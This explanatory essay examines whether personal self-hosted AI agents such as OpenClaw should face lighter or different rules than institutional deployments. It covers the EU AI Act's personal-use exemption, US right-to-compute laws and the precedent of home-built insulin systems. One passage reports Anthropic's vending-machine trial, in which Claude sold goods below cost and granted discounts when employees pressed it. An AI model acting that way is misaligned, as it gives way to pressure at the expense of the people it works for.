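# Should personal self-hosted AI agents face different rules than institutional deployments?

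## What a personal self-hosted agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as sending email, running code or buying things, with limited human supervision. A self-hosted agent runs on a machine its user controls, such as a home computer or a rented server, rather than as a company's service. A personal agent is one that a private individual runs for their own, non-professional purposes. An institutional deployment is one that a company, public body or other organisation runs in its work. In both cases, the operator is whoever starts the agent and can stop it.

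Whether personal self-hosted agents and institutional deployments should face different rules was a fairly academic question until the winter of 2025–26. Then OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, made personal agents accessible to people who do not write code. Its users connect it to their email, calendars and files, and in some cases to share-trading accounts, and give it instructions by text message. Rival programs work in much the same way. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs of this type and derives a common design from them.

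### From message to action

OpenClaw's gateway is a program that runs all the time and links the user's chat apps to a language model. Some of the text the model produces consists of requests to use tools, which are small programs that write a file, search the web, send an email or execute a command on the computer. Users can add skills, which are written descriptions of how to combine tools for a job, sometimes bundled with other people's software. By about May 2026, online marketplaces offered more than a million skills. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill is not a fixed script. The model's output at the time determines which tools run, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days.

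A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so OpenClaw stores memory in plain text files and a small database on the user's disk. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined a February 2026 version of OpenClaw to learn what evidence an agent leaves behind. They found nearly everything in one hidden folder: settings, memories, full transcripts, scheduled tasks, and the credentials for the user's chat accounts and model service.

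Pirch and colleagues trace a simple task through the system. The user texts: "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The gateway checks that the owner has allowed the sender to give instructions. It then assembles a long prompt for the model, containing standing instructions, the recent conversation, relevant memories (such as the user's home town) and a description of each available tool and skill. According to freeCodeCamp's guide to the program, the model can access only the history and capabilities included in this prompt.

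The model returns either a reply for the user or a structured request for a tool, in this case a call to a weather service. The model cannot make the call itself, so OpenClaw makes it, adds the forecast to the text and sends all of it back to the model. The next output might be a request to write the figures to a file. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete or the program reaches its step limit. The gateway then sends a closing message to the chat app. Depending on the settings, the user may see little of the steps in between.

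The agent can also start without a message. In earlier versions, a timer called the heartbeat ran the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of account, so that it could raise anything needing attention. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, scheduled jobs have since replaced the heartbeat, and a new installation comes with one named "Proactive check", which also usually runs every 30 minutes. The owner can edit or delete this job. Otherwise, the agent runs dozens of times a day with access to the owner's accounts while the owner is doing something else.

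Owners can limit what the agent does. OpenClaw can confine commands to a sealed-off part of the machine and hold risky actions until a person approves them. Written instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard, since later text can override them. The operator decides how strict these controls are, and users seem well aware of this. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts about people's own experience with OpenClaw. Users' concerns clustered around the conditions they had set before a task began: what it cost, what the agent could access, what it recorded, and when it had to ask. The agent had delivered what the user valued in 67.7% of posts about getting tasks done, but in only 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. The lower figure suggests that supervising an agent is the part ordinary users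 find hard, though it doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people who write about risk mostly have a complaint.

Agents are also hard to supervise after the fact. Gruber and Hilgert note that identical inputs can leave different traces, and that an investigator has to separate what the agent did from what its user asked for, knew about or intended. A conventional program's actions usually match its user's requests, knowledge and intentions more closely.

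### Who runs it, where the model runs, and for whom

"Self-hosted" describes only who runs the program. Regulation also needs to consider where the model runs and whose purposes the agent serves. The term sounds like a complete description, and the project's slogans reinforce that impression. The foundation behind the software, for example, promises ["Your agent, your machine, your rules"].

The usual way to set up OpenClaw requires an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's service, with the use billed to an account. The developers advise using the strongest recent model available, for security as well as quality, and a home computer cannot run the largest models. A typical installation therefore acts locally, but its model runs in a company's data centre. The user's prompts go there too, along with any memories and file contents the gateway adds to them. The project's FAQ says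 users can instead run a model on their own hardware so that all data can stay on the device. This requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without its developer's involvement. The difference matters a great deal for enforcing rules, because a company that serves a model can cut a customer off, but nobody can withdraw a model that is already on someone's disk.

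Even the paid services vary. OpenRouter, which sells access to many firms' models through one account, publishes a usage page for *OpenClaw*. In a recent month, the most-used model there was Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese firm StepFun. It processed 6.29 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about five times as many as the next model. The page excludes people who buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer, so it cannot show the overall ranking, but it does show that a good deal of the traffic goes to companies outside the United States and Europe.

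The software does not distinguish between personal and business purposes, and one installation could serve both. The same gateway can serve one person's laptop or a whole team, and according to the documentation, "configuration is the only difference". The FAQ covers personal briefings and reminders. It also confirms that OpenClaw can find sales leads and draft advertisements for a software business, though the developers want a human to approve anything before it goes out.

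The table sets the three distinctions against each other.

| | For private purposes | For an organisation's work |
|---|---|---|
| User runs the program and the model | OpenClaw with an open-weight model on a home computer, sorting family documents | A small firm's OpenClaw and open-weight model on an office server |
| User runs the program, a company runs the model | OpenClaw on a laptop or rented server, paying for a commercial model | An employee's own OpenClaw, connected to work email |
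| A company runs both | OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse | A hosted coding assistant that a firm buys for its programmers |

Personal self-hosted agents are the upper two cells of the private column. Dots and Muse do similar errands for similar people. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, Fortune reported in December 2026. But each is run by a company that can change or stop every copy at once, and regulators know where to find that company.

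An agent that an employee uses for work is hard to classify as personal or institutional. The employee chose, installed and controls it, perhaps without telling anyone, but it handles the employer's data and acts in the employer's name. Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026) links to a February story about Meta and other AI companies restricting the use of OpenClaw over security fears.

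### OpenClaw's history and how many people use it

Steinberger started the program in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) used the code's change history to date its names, which were warelay in November, Clawdis in December, Clawdbot from early January 2026, Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw on January 30. O'Reilly's short history dates Clawdbot to November, which is a little too early. The name Clawd was a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Steinberger dropped it after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider.

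In mid-February he joined OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would be an open-source project within a foundation, with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, lists OpenAI as one of several donors and says that donors neither own nor direct the project.

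OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added shared sessions, role-based permissions and audit records. In *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, Franzen (2026) saw the release as a shift from a personal tool to one an organisation could deploy for its staff. The best-known personal agent is therefore becoming an institutional one as well, on the same code.

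Nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw, and the published figures measure other things. The most common is the number of stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. OpenClaw had 100,000 by the end of January 2026 and more than 360,000 by May. In August, Cochran (2026) called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. By September it had roughly 389,000 stars and its rival Hermes Agent had 243,000, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), a machine-written news summary. OpenClaw's growth had slowed sharply by then, which fits Franzen's observation that public interest peaked in March.

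A star is a bookmark, though, and anyone with a GitHub account can add one without installing the agent. Few people remove a star when they lose interest, and the count leaves out anyone who runs the agent without ever visiting GitHub.

The foundation's headline figure is "4.5 million new claws being born every week". This seems to count downloads or new installations rather than people, since 4.5 million new users a week would be more than 230 million a year, which is not believable. Downloads and installations add up quickly because one person may install a program many times and automated systems download new copies whenever they rebuild a server.

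The project's telemetry page explains why it has no better data. Each installation normally checks for updates once a day, but the check carries no identifier, and owners can turn it off. The developers have designed a separate, anonymous count of installations. They say it would measure installations, "not people or engagement", and they had not yet switched it on.

Internet scans for visible servers, by contrast, undercount installations. OpenClaw's control panel by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so an outside scan misses installations that keep that setting. It finds those whose owners opened them to the network, on purpose or by mistake, but the results don't show whether a server is rented by a hobbyist or run by a company.

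The firmest figure is for a much smaller group. In a talk reported by The AI Corner, Steinberger said that more than 18,000 different people had filed a problem report or proposed a change in eight months, and that almost 3,000 had code in the program. Those are the enthusiasts, so the number of ordinary users must be a good deal higher. A reasonable guess, but only a guess, is somewhere between the hundreds of thousands and the low millions. A government that wanted to register personal agents would start without a list of them or a reliable total.

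### What different rules could mean

"Different" does not have to mean "looser". A legislator has at least these options:

- Full exemption. A personal-use exemption frees private, non-commercial activity from duties that apply to the same activity when a business does it.
- Lighter duties. An individual might have to secure an agent and stop it when it goes wrong, without the paperwork that a company must produce.
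- Permission on conditions. A person could run an agent after registering it or passing a test, say, or as long as it stays under a limit on what it can spend.
- Stricter duties. The law could ask more of individuals than of companies, on the ground that a household has no security staff and may be unable to pay for the damage its agent does.
- Duties on suppliers. The law could leave users alone and bind the firms that sell access to models, run the skill marketplaces or distribute the software.

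A country might combine these, for example by exempting the person who runs an agent at home but still requiring the model company to watch for abuse.

The debate has four main positions. One is to exempt personal use, because what people do with their own machines and accounts is mostly their own business. Another is to hold everyone to the same duties, because a stranger harmed by an agent is no better off if its operator is an amateur. A third is to let individuals run agents but attach requirements that grow with what the agent can do, much as governments license amateur radio. The fourth is to put the duties on suppliers, because a regulator can find and inspect a few dozen firms far more easily than a million households.

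## How current law treats individuals and organisations that run agents

The European Union's AI Act already distinguishes between a person who runs an agent at home and a company that runs the same agent at work. It applies directly to people and firms in every member state. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Most of these duties fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A travel agency that installs OpenClaw for its staff is a deployer. If it built its own agent, it would also be a provider.

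### Who counts as a private user

Two provisions of the EU AI Act exempt individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". Paragraph 10 of *Article 2* makes the same exception by exempting individuals, but not companies, from deployers' obligations when their activity is "purely personal" and non-professional.

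The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) treat an activity as professional rather than personal if it regularly brings a person economic benefit, or if it forms part of a business, trade, job or freelance practice. A homeowner with a face-recognition camera at the front door is a private user, but a freelance journalist or a doctor who uses the same technology for work is a deployer. Criminal activity never counts as purely personal, even when nobody makes money from it. Other unlawful conduct can count as purely personal, in which case the AI Act's deployer duties don't apply but other laws still do, including data protection law, which has its own household exemption.

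This test depends on the user's purpose, not on how many other people the activity affects. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) list deep fakes that an individual makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media as an example of exempt use. A May draft had suggested that at least some publicly posted deep fakes would not be exempt. By the same logic, an agent that sends a thousand unwanted emails for its owner's private purposes is still in personal use, unless the emails amount to a crime. Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

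An employee who connects a private OpenClaw agent to a work inbox is hard to classify under the Act. A company is normally the deployer of any AI system its staff use under its instructions, and the staff are not separate deployers. But the Commission ties deployment to responsibility for the decision to use the system, and an employer who doesn't know about the agent has made no such decision. The employee's use is not personal either, so the employee is arguably the sole deployer, with duties written with organisations in mind.

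### How much the exemption is worth

So far the exemption makes little difference to private users, because a company running an ordinary agent also has few duties under the Act. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act that most AI systems carry no additional legal obligations.

Suppose a shop and a private individual both use OpenClaw to sort email and book travel. The shop must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. It must also label any deep fakes its agent produces and any text on matters of public interest that the agent publishes without human review. The private individual has neither duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened the literacy duty in July 2026.

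The difference grows when an agent performs a task the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing someone's creditworthiness. A deployer must then follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, appoint a competent person to oversee it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. The Omnibus delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for such uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a company presumably could not avoid these duties by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps.

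For a stranger who receives a message from an agent, the most important rule is Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which binds the system's provider rather than the business or individual running the agent. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless that is obvious. The European Commission applies this to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts, and expects them to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It does not apply when a person properly reviews a message and sends it. An owner, whether a hobbyist or a bank, who deletes the disclosure from the agent's standing instructions seems to break no deployer duty.

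There is some doubt about whom the Act's outright bans bind. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that Article 5, which contains them, names neither providers nor deployers. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban is more specific about use, which is unlawful only where "the deployer" uses the system for that purpose. On the Commission's reading, a private individual using an open-weight image model at home is not a deployer unless the activity is a crime. How far the ban applies to private use at home may therefore depend on national criminal law.

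### Building an agent for one's own use

The personal-use exemption covers deployers but does not mention providers. A private individual can be a provider, because the definition includes "a natural or legal person" who develops an AI system and puts it into service. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union". Read literally, these definitions make someone who writes an agent and uses it to manage their own inbox both its provider and its deployer, and the exemption covers them only as a deployer.

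The Commission's guidance partly supports that reading. In 2025 the European Commission wrote that an operator who develops a system and then uses it is both provider and deployer, and stressed that personal use removes only the deployer's duties. But its examples of own use all involve organisations, such as a public authority that builds a tool to predict benefit fraud. The July 2026 guidelines likewise mention "a company or another organisation" with an in-house chatbot.

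*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the case for reading the Act broadly enough to cover the most capable systems that AI companies keep in-house. Pistillo infers that to "supply" a system means to make it available, which a developer can do for itself, and that "own use" therefore covers in-house systems, but treats the question as open. The argument does not depend on the developer's size, so if it holds for a frontier laboratory, it also holds for a hobbyist.

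How the law treats a hobbyist depends largely on what they did. Someone who installs OpenClaw as it comes has developed nothing, and is most naturally seen as only a user. However, OpenClaw arrives without a model, and the user completes it by connecting one. The European Commission places open-source tools and other components outside the transparency duties if they are not AI systems in themselves. If OpenClaw were only a component, the person who connected it to a model would have assembled the AI system. A regulator is unlikely to take that view, because OpenClaw's makers offer it as a ready-made agent, but the definitions do not clearly rule it out.

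A hobbyist who writes an agent from scratch around a commercial model is more likely to count as a provider. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promotes, warns companies that they may become providers if they build a system on OpenAI's models and put it into service under their own name. The hobbyist has developed a system in the same sense. Their best defence is probably the condition about a name, since a script on someone's laptop, unlike a company's in-house chatbot, may have no name at all. The system's "intended purpose" is also hard to identify, because Article 3(12) defines it by reference to instructions, sales material and technical documents that a hobbyist never writes. Someone who is still experimenting can rely on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a system goes into service. However, that exclusion does not cover tests in real-world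 conditions, and an agent with access to a real inbox is probably past the experimental stage.

The literal reading would also, oddly, make the hobbyist a provider for running the agent alone but not for giving a copy to a friend who uses it only for private errands. The gift would not place the system on the market, because that requires a commercial activity and there is none here. It would not put the system into service for somebody else either, because that means supplying it to a deployer, and a private user is not one. Legislators can hardly have intended this, which is a reason to expect a court to read "own use" as in-house use by organisations.

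If a court did take the literal view, the burden on the hobbyist would depend on the agent. An ordinary agent would have to tell strangers that it is an AI, which is easy to program and reasonable to require. It would also have to mark the text and images it generates so that software can detect them, which is much harder. According to CMS, the Commission accepts that no single technique yet meets the requirements for every type of content and expects providers to combine several. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026.

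A literal reading of the law would place heavy duties on people who build their own high-risk systems. One of the Commission's examples is emotion-recognition software that an autistic person uses privately. The company that sells it must meet all the requirements for a high-risk system, and the buyer has no duties. If the autistic person wrote the software instead, the provider's duties would fall on them. From December 2027 these would include a conformity assessment, a quality management system and an entry in an EU database.

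Article 25 has the same effect. Any third party who changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A parent who sets up OpenClaw to score applicants for a nanny's job might become a provider this way. Under the Omnibus, the original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It does not have to help the new provider if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

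Publishing an agent's code would rarely exempt a hobbyist from the rules. Paragraph 12 of *Article 2* exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except high-risk systems and those under the transparency rules. The transparency rules cover agents that exchange messages with people, so nearly every personal agent falls outside the exemption. Agents whose code is kept private do not qualify either.

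The European Parliament and Council left Article 2(10) and the definitions of provider and deployer unchanged in the Omnibus, although OpenClaw was already famous when they adopted it. They extended some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones. An authority that read the law literally could therefore let a company with 200 staff use a simplified form for its technical documentation but require the full version from a hobbyist, who has no firm. Adding a few words to Article 2(10) to cover people who develop a system solely for their own personal use would fix this. Meanwhile, the risk to any particular hobbyist is small because authorities have little reason to look for one.

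### A law that predates agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are mostly pessimistic about whether the Act suits agents. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they pressed for them, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, an improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The failure lay in how the agent behaved over weeks rather than in any one output, and they argue that the Act's measures of performance, which are accuracy, consistency and robustness, are poorly suited to that kind of failure.

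Gardhouse and colleagues trace the misfit to how legislators pictured AI. The Act works best for systems with clear limits at release, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of responsibility. A self-hosted agent fits this description poorly, because its owner adds skills after installation and may switch models from one week to the next. When something goes wrong, the model company, the OpenClaw Foundation, the author of a skill and the owner may each have contributed. The researchers also find that the Act deals inadequately with agents that carry personal data between private and professional settings, and the personal-use exemption depends on telling those settings apart.

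The EU also divides supervision. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office has exclusive power over most AI systems whose model comes from the same corporate group as the system. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI's Dots, while national authorities would supervise an OpenClaw installation that runs on another firm's model. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that governments lack the technical expertise and money to oversee agents well. Their criticisms apply to institutional deployments as much as to personal ones. Extending the Act's deployer duties to households would therefore apply rules that don't fit agents very well in companies either.

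### China, Singapore, Britain and the American states

China's restrictions fall mainly on institutions. In March 2026 the authorities curbed the use of OpenClaw in state bodies and banks, but in practice private individuals remain free to run it at home. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has taken the unusual step of addressing a draft guide on agents to individuals as well as organisations, but the guide is not binding. The government's May 2026 opinions on agents also create no duties for people at home, because documents of this type set a direction for officials, who may later turn it into rules. Singapore has issued advisories that recommend precautions, with no penalty for ignoring them.

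Britain's competition regulator has written guidance on AI agents for traders, meaning people who act in the course of a business. According to Reed Smith's summary, *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, traders should have humans regularly review what their agents do, including the prices they show and how they handle refunds and complaints, and should act quickly when an agent breaks the rules. The guidance is not itself law, but the consumer law behind it binds traders. UK regulators also addressed firms in a joint statement on 30 October 2026, which is not legislation either. Neither document covers customers who use agents, so if a shop's agent haggles with a shopper's agent, the guidance applies only to the shop's side.

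American state legislators have mostly regulated businesses. California's Senate Bill 53 is binding and, as Pistillo notes, requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their own models. It covers a handful of companies and does not apply to those who merely run an agent, whether at home or at work.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, defined developers and deployers as people doing business in the state. That wording avoids the EU's own-use problem, because a hobbyist who builds an agent for private errands is not doing business. Colorado has since revised the law, so the definition is better evidence of where legislators first drew the line than of what the law requires today.

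Texas is the exception, because its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, whether or not they are a business. Hobbyists can comply fairly easily, since the law mainly forbids intentional abuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. Ordinary liability law applies to both hobbyists and companies, and California's AB 316 prevents either from using the defence that the AI acted on its own.

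## The case for exempting personal use

Supporters of a full exemption would keep that liability law and remove most of the additional duties. Someone running an agent on their own machine for private purposes would not have to register it, pass a test, keep technical documentation, pay for an audit or assess its risks in advance. Under EU law, people who build an agent for themselves would gain the exemption that private deployers already have. The exemption would end once the owner sold the agent's services or used it for their job.

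If personal use were exempt, criminal law would still apply, as would negligence lawsuits and the owner's contracts with banks and model companies. In *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, Chinault said a broader New Hampshire bill would likewise not stop the state enforcing "consumer protection, safety, privacy, or criminal laws". He works for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation of new technology. Barkley and Chinault write in *right to compute explained*, "The right to compute is not a right to break the law."

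These remaining laws work best when the owner meant to do harm. If an agent shares a stranger's medical details by mistake, a prosecutor will usually struggle to show intent. The stranger then has to find the owner, prove carelessness and hope the owner can pay. So the exemption would mostly remove duties meant to prevent accidents, and its supporters need reasons to think those duties do little good in a private home.

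### Property, privacy and expression

Daniel Zolnikov, the Republican state senator behind Montana's Right to Compute Act, told Murphy (2025) that "the right to compute is basically the right to use technology". His examples were tools, vehicles and the printing press. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, made a constitutional argument to New Hampshire's legislators that people cannot fully exercise their rights to free speech and property today unless they are free to use technology.

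Applied to agents, the argument is roughly that people may own a computer, run any lawful program on it and use that program to answer their email. On this view, an agent is one more program, so the government has to explain why running one needs permission.

Privacy matters most in enforcement. An inspector who examined a household agent's records would be reading the family's letters and quite possibly its bank statements. Auditing a travel agency's agent would intrude much less on anyone's private life.

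The claim about expression also has some legal support. American federal courts have accepted since the 1990s that source code can be protected speech, at first in cases about exporting encryption software. But they also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, and still upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function.

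The main weakness of the liberty argument is that an agent does much more than a DVD program. Zolnikov's example of vehicles illustrates this. A car is private property, but its owner generally needs a licence, registration and insurance to drive it on a public road, and much less to drive it around a private field. An agent that sorts family photographs is like the car in the field, while one that emails strangers or bids in auctions is like the car on the road. The privacy argument has a similar limit, because the owner's files include letters from other people, who never agreed to let an agent read them.

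The liberty argument is a good reason not to regulate what an agent does on its owner's machine, but it is much weaker when the agent's actions affect other people.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana wrote the liberty argument into law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computing resources include software and machine learning, so an AI agent counts. Restrictions include permits, tests and conditions as well as bans. The Act applies to state and local restrictions but not federal ones.

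The Act's wording follows strict scrutiny, the toughest standard American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive means could achieve. Its examples include dealing with deception and fraud and protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.

Suppose a Montana agency wanted everyone with a personal agent to register it. The agency would need evidence that these agents harm the public and that a register would reduce the harm. It would also have to show that narrower measures, such as enforcing existing fraud law or registering only agents that can spend money, would not work. A general register would probably fail this test.

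Other rules would be more likely to survive a court challenge. A ban on using agents to impersonate people should survive, since the interests listed in the Act cover deception. A rule that agents must tell strangers they are AI has a decent chance for the same reason. The fate of a minimum security standard, such as keeping an agent's control panel off the open internet, is harder to predict. It would burden the owner very little, but the listed interests do not cover carelessness. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could either uphold the standard or strike it down.

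The Act is weaker than it sounds. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or override it with a new law, and it mainly constrains agencies, counties and cities. It protects only "lawful purposes", and the legislature decides what is lawful. It also describes the restrictions it covers as infringing "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court might take this to mean that an owner must first prove such an infringement, in which case the Act would add little to Montana's constitution. The Act also doesn't set out how an owner would bring a challenge. Chinault suggested that New Hampshire add a procedure for disputes to its own bill.

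The Act, though, does not distinguish between homes and institutions, so a bank's agent gets the same protection as a teenager's. This matters most for the question of different rules. "Privately" seems to mean "not by the government", and the definition of a deployer covers both individuals and companies. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* describes the Act as a guarantee for both individuals and organisations.

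Montana's Act gives individuals freedom but does not impose strict rules on companies. Its only duty for deployers is to write a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure and make, or help make, consequential decisions. They may write the policy after the system is running. Legislators replaced a reference to "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with this policy requirement.

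### Bills in other states

The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislators drafted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), is nearly identical to Montana's law. It gives legislators in other states a ready-made text, but no other state appears to have adopted a right to compute in 2026.

New Hampshire came closest. Its House rejected a constitutional amendment on January 7, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). Unlike Montana's statute, the amendment would have bound future legislatures. The House then passed an ordinary bill, HB 1124, by voice vote on March 11, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) confirms that the bill did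 not become law. House members may have been more enthusiastic about it than the people who wrote to them. The campaign group NH Cornerstone's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) counts 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favour.

An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The page for the Ohio House of Representatives' *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists no later vote by the full House. South Carolina's bill was still in committee in January, the date of the last action recorded in the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). An Idaho bill failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

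The committee's version of the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is more explicit than Montana's about whom it restrains. It binds state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the Ohio General Assembly. It also counts a public body's rules for its own employees' use of AI as a compelling interest. That is a small step towards separating institutional from private use, but it does not distinguish companies from households.

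Home users hardly feature in the debate over these bills. *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (Thierer, 2026) argует mainly from economic growth and competition with China. FastDemocracy lists twelve witnesses, and the only opponent among them was the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group. According to Gizmodo, critics warn that large corporations would benefit most, because the laws would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects.

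Barkley and Chinault offer a domestic example, in which a family needs the state's permission to run a powerful server or AI model at home. The closest real proposal they cite is California's SB 1047, and they concede that its thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers. They worry that a state that licenses the largest systems could later lower the threshold. That's possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone is trying to license home servers now.

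### Home-built insulin systems

Another argument for an exemption is that the owner takes most of the risk. The agent might delete the owner's inbox or waste the owner's money. In *Personal digital sovereignty*, an essay in favour of running AI models at home, the software developer Rašić (2026) compares software to a kitchen knife: "If you misuse a tool, that's on you."

The best precedent comes from medicine. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, and too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. In the mid-2010s, some of them got tired of waiting for manufacturers to automate the dosing and did it themselves. Dana Lewis, who has the condition, and Scott Leibrand published a design called OpenAPS in 2015. Other free systems include AndroidAPS and Loop.

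The parts are mostly commercial. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading about every five minutes to a phone or small computer. With each new reading, the software predicts where the level is heading and adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Many early builders looked for old pumps with a security flaw that let their own software send the pump commands. The projects publish code and instructions, and users assemble the systems themselves.

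In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned patients against using unauthorised systems after a patient using one received an insulin overdose that needed medical treatment. The warning did not forbid people to build systems for their own use. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop that a non-profit had put through the normal review. The same basic design therefore came under different rules depending on whether an organisation offered it to patients or people built it at home.

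Open-source insulin delivery systems have had good results. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) report a randomised trial of 97 children and adults in New Zealand. Over 24 weeks, people using an open-source system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%. In the comparison group, who had pumps and sensors without the automation, it fell from 58% to 54%. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. Lewis helped create the algorithm, which is a reason for some caution, though random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. The research team also trained and supported the participants, so the trial is better evidence about the software than about amateurs assembling it alone.

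*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to ordinary home use. It followed 558 people who had started using Loop. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. Reported severe lows fell from 181 to about 19 per 100 person-years, but the earlier figure relied on people's memories and there was no comparison group. The participants were also volunteers who had chosen a demanding project and were already managing their diabetes fairly well.

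This is strong evidence that private individuals can manage a lethal risk without prior approval, and that others may benefit from what they learn. A strict rule against home-built systems would probably have left many people in worse health.

The example of home-built insulin systems applies only partly to agents. A dosing error mainly hurts the person who chose the system, although parents also build these systems for their children, and a driver with low blood sugar can hit someone else. An agent's ordinary work involves other people's inboxes, accounts and data, and evidence from actual incidents is needed to establish how often those people are harmed. Insulin users also get a glucose reading every five minutes, so they can check whether the system is working, while an agent's owner may see little of what it did. Building an insulin system takes patience and some technical skill, which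 probably puts off careless people, whereas OpenClaw became popular because it required so little of either.

### Power over other people

Some supporters would exempt individuals because they have less power over others. A bank that uses an agent to assess loans can affect thousands of applicants, who cannot easily go elsewhere and may never learn why it refused them. A person who uses one to compare mortgages affects hardly anyone else. Duties to explain decisions, test for bias and provide human oversight make sense for the bank, but the mortgage shopper is not making decisions about other people.

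Zolnikov's other bills fit this view better than his Right to Compute Act does. Murphy reports that Zolnikov also sponsored Montana's 2023 consumer data protection law and a bill to protect people's neural data (recordings of their brain activity). He said the neural data bill "puts the consumer in charge of the conversation". These measures restrain organisations that hold information about people and leave individuals free to use their own tools.

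But a private individual can have power over other people too. A parent who uses an agent to score applicants for a nanny job is making a hiring decision, and a jealous ex-partner can use one to watch someone's public accounts day and night. Agents also make it easy for one person to contact thousands of strangers. Other personal-use exemptions limit scale directly, for instance by capping how many plants a home grower may keep, but the usual case for exempting agents includes no such cap. The argument about power therefore supports exempting most personal tasks, but not everything a private individual might do.

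### The cost of compliance

Paperwork is a proportionally much larger burden for a person than for a company. If a risk assessment takes 40 hours, that is 12 minutes per employee at a company with 200 employees. For someone who set up an agent to save an hour a week on email, it would use up most of the time saved in the first year. Many people would give up, and others would ignore the rule.

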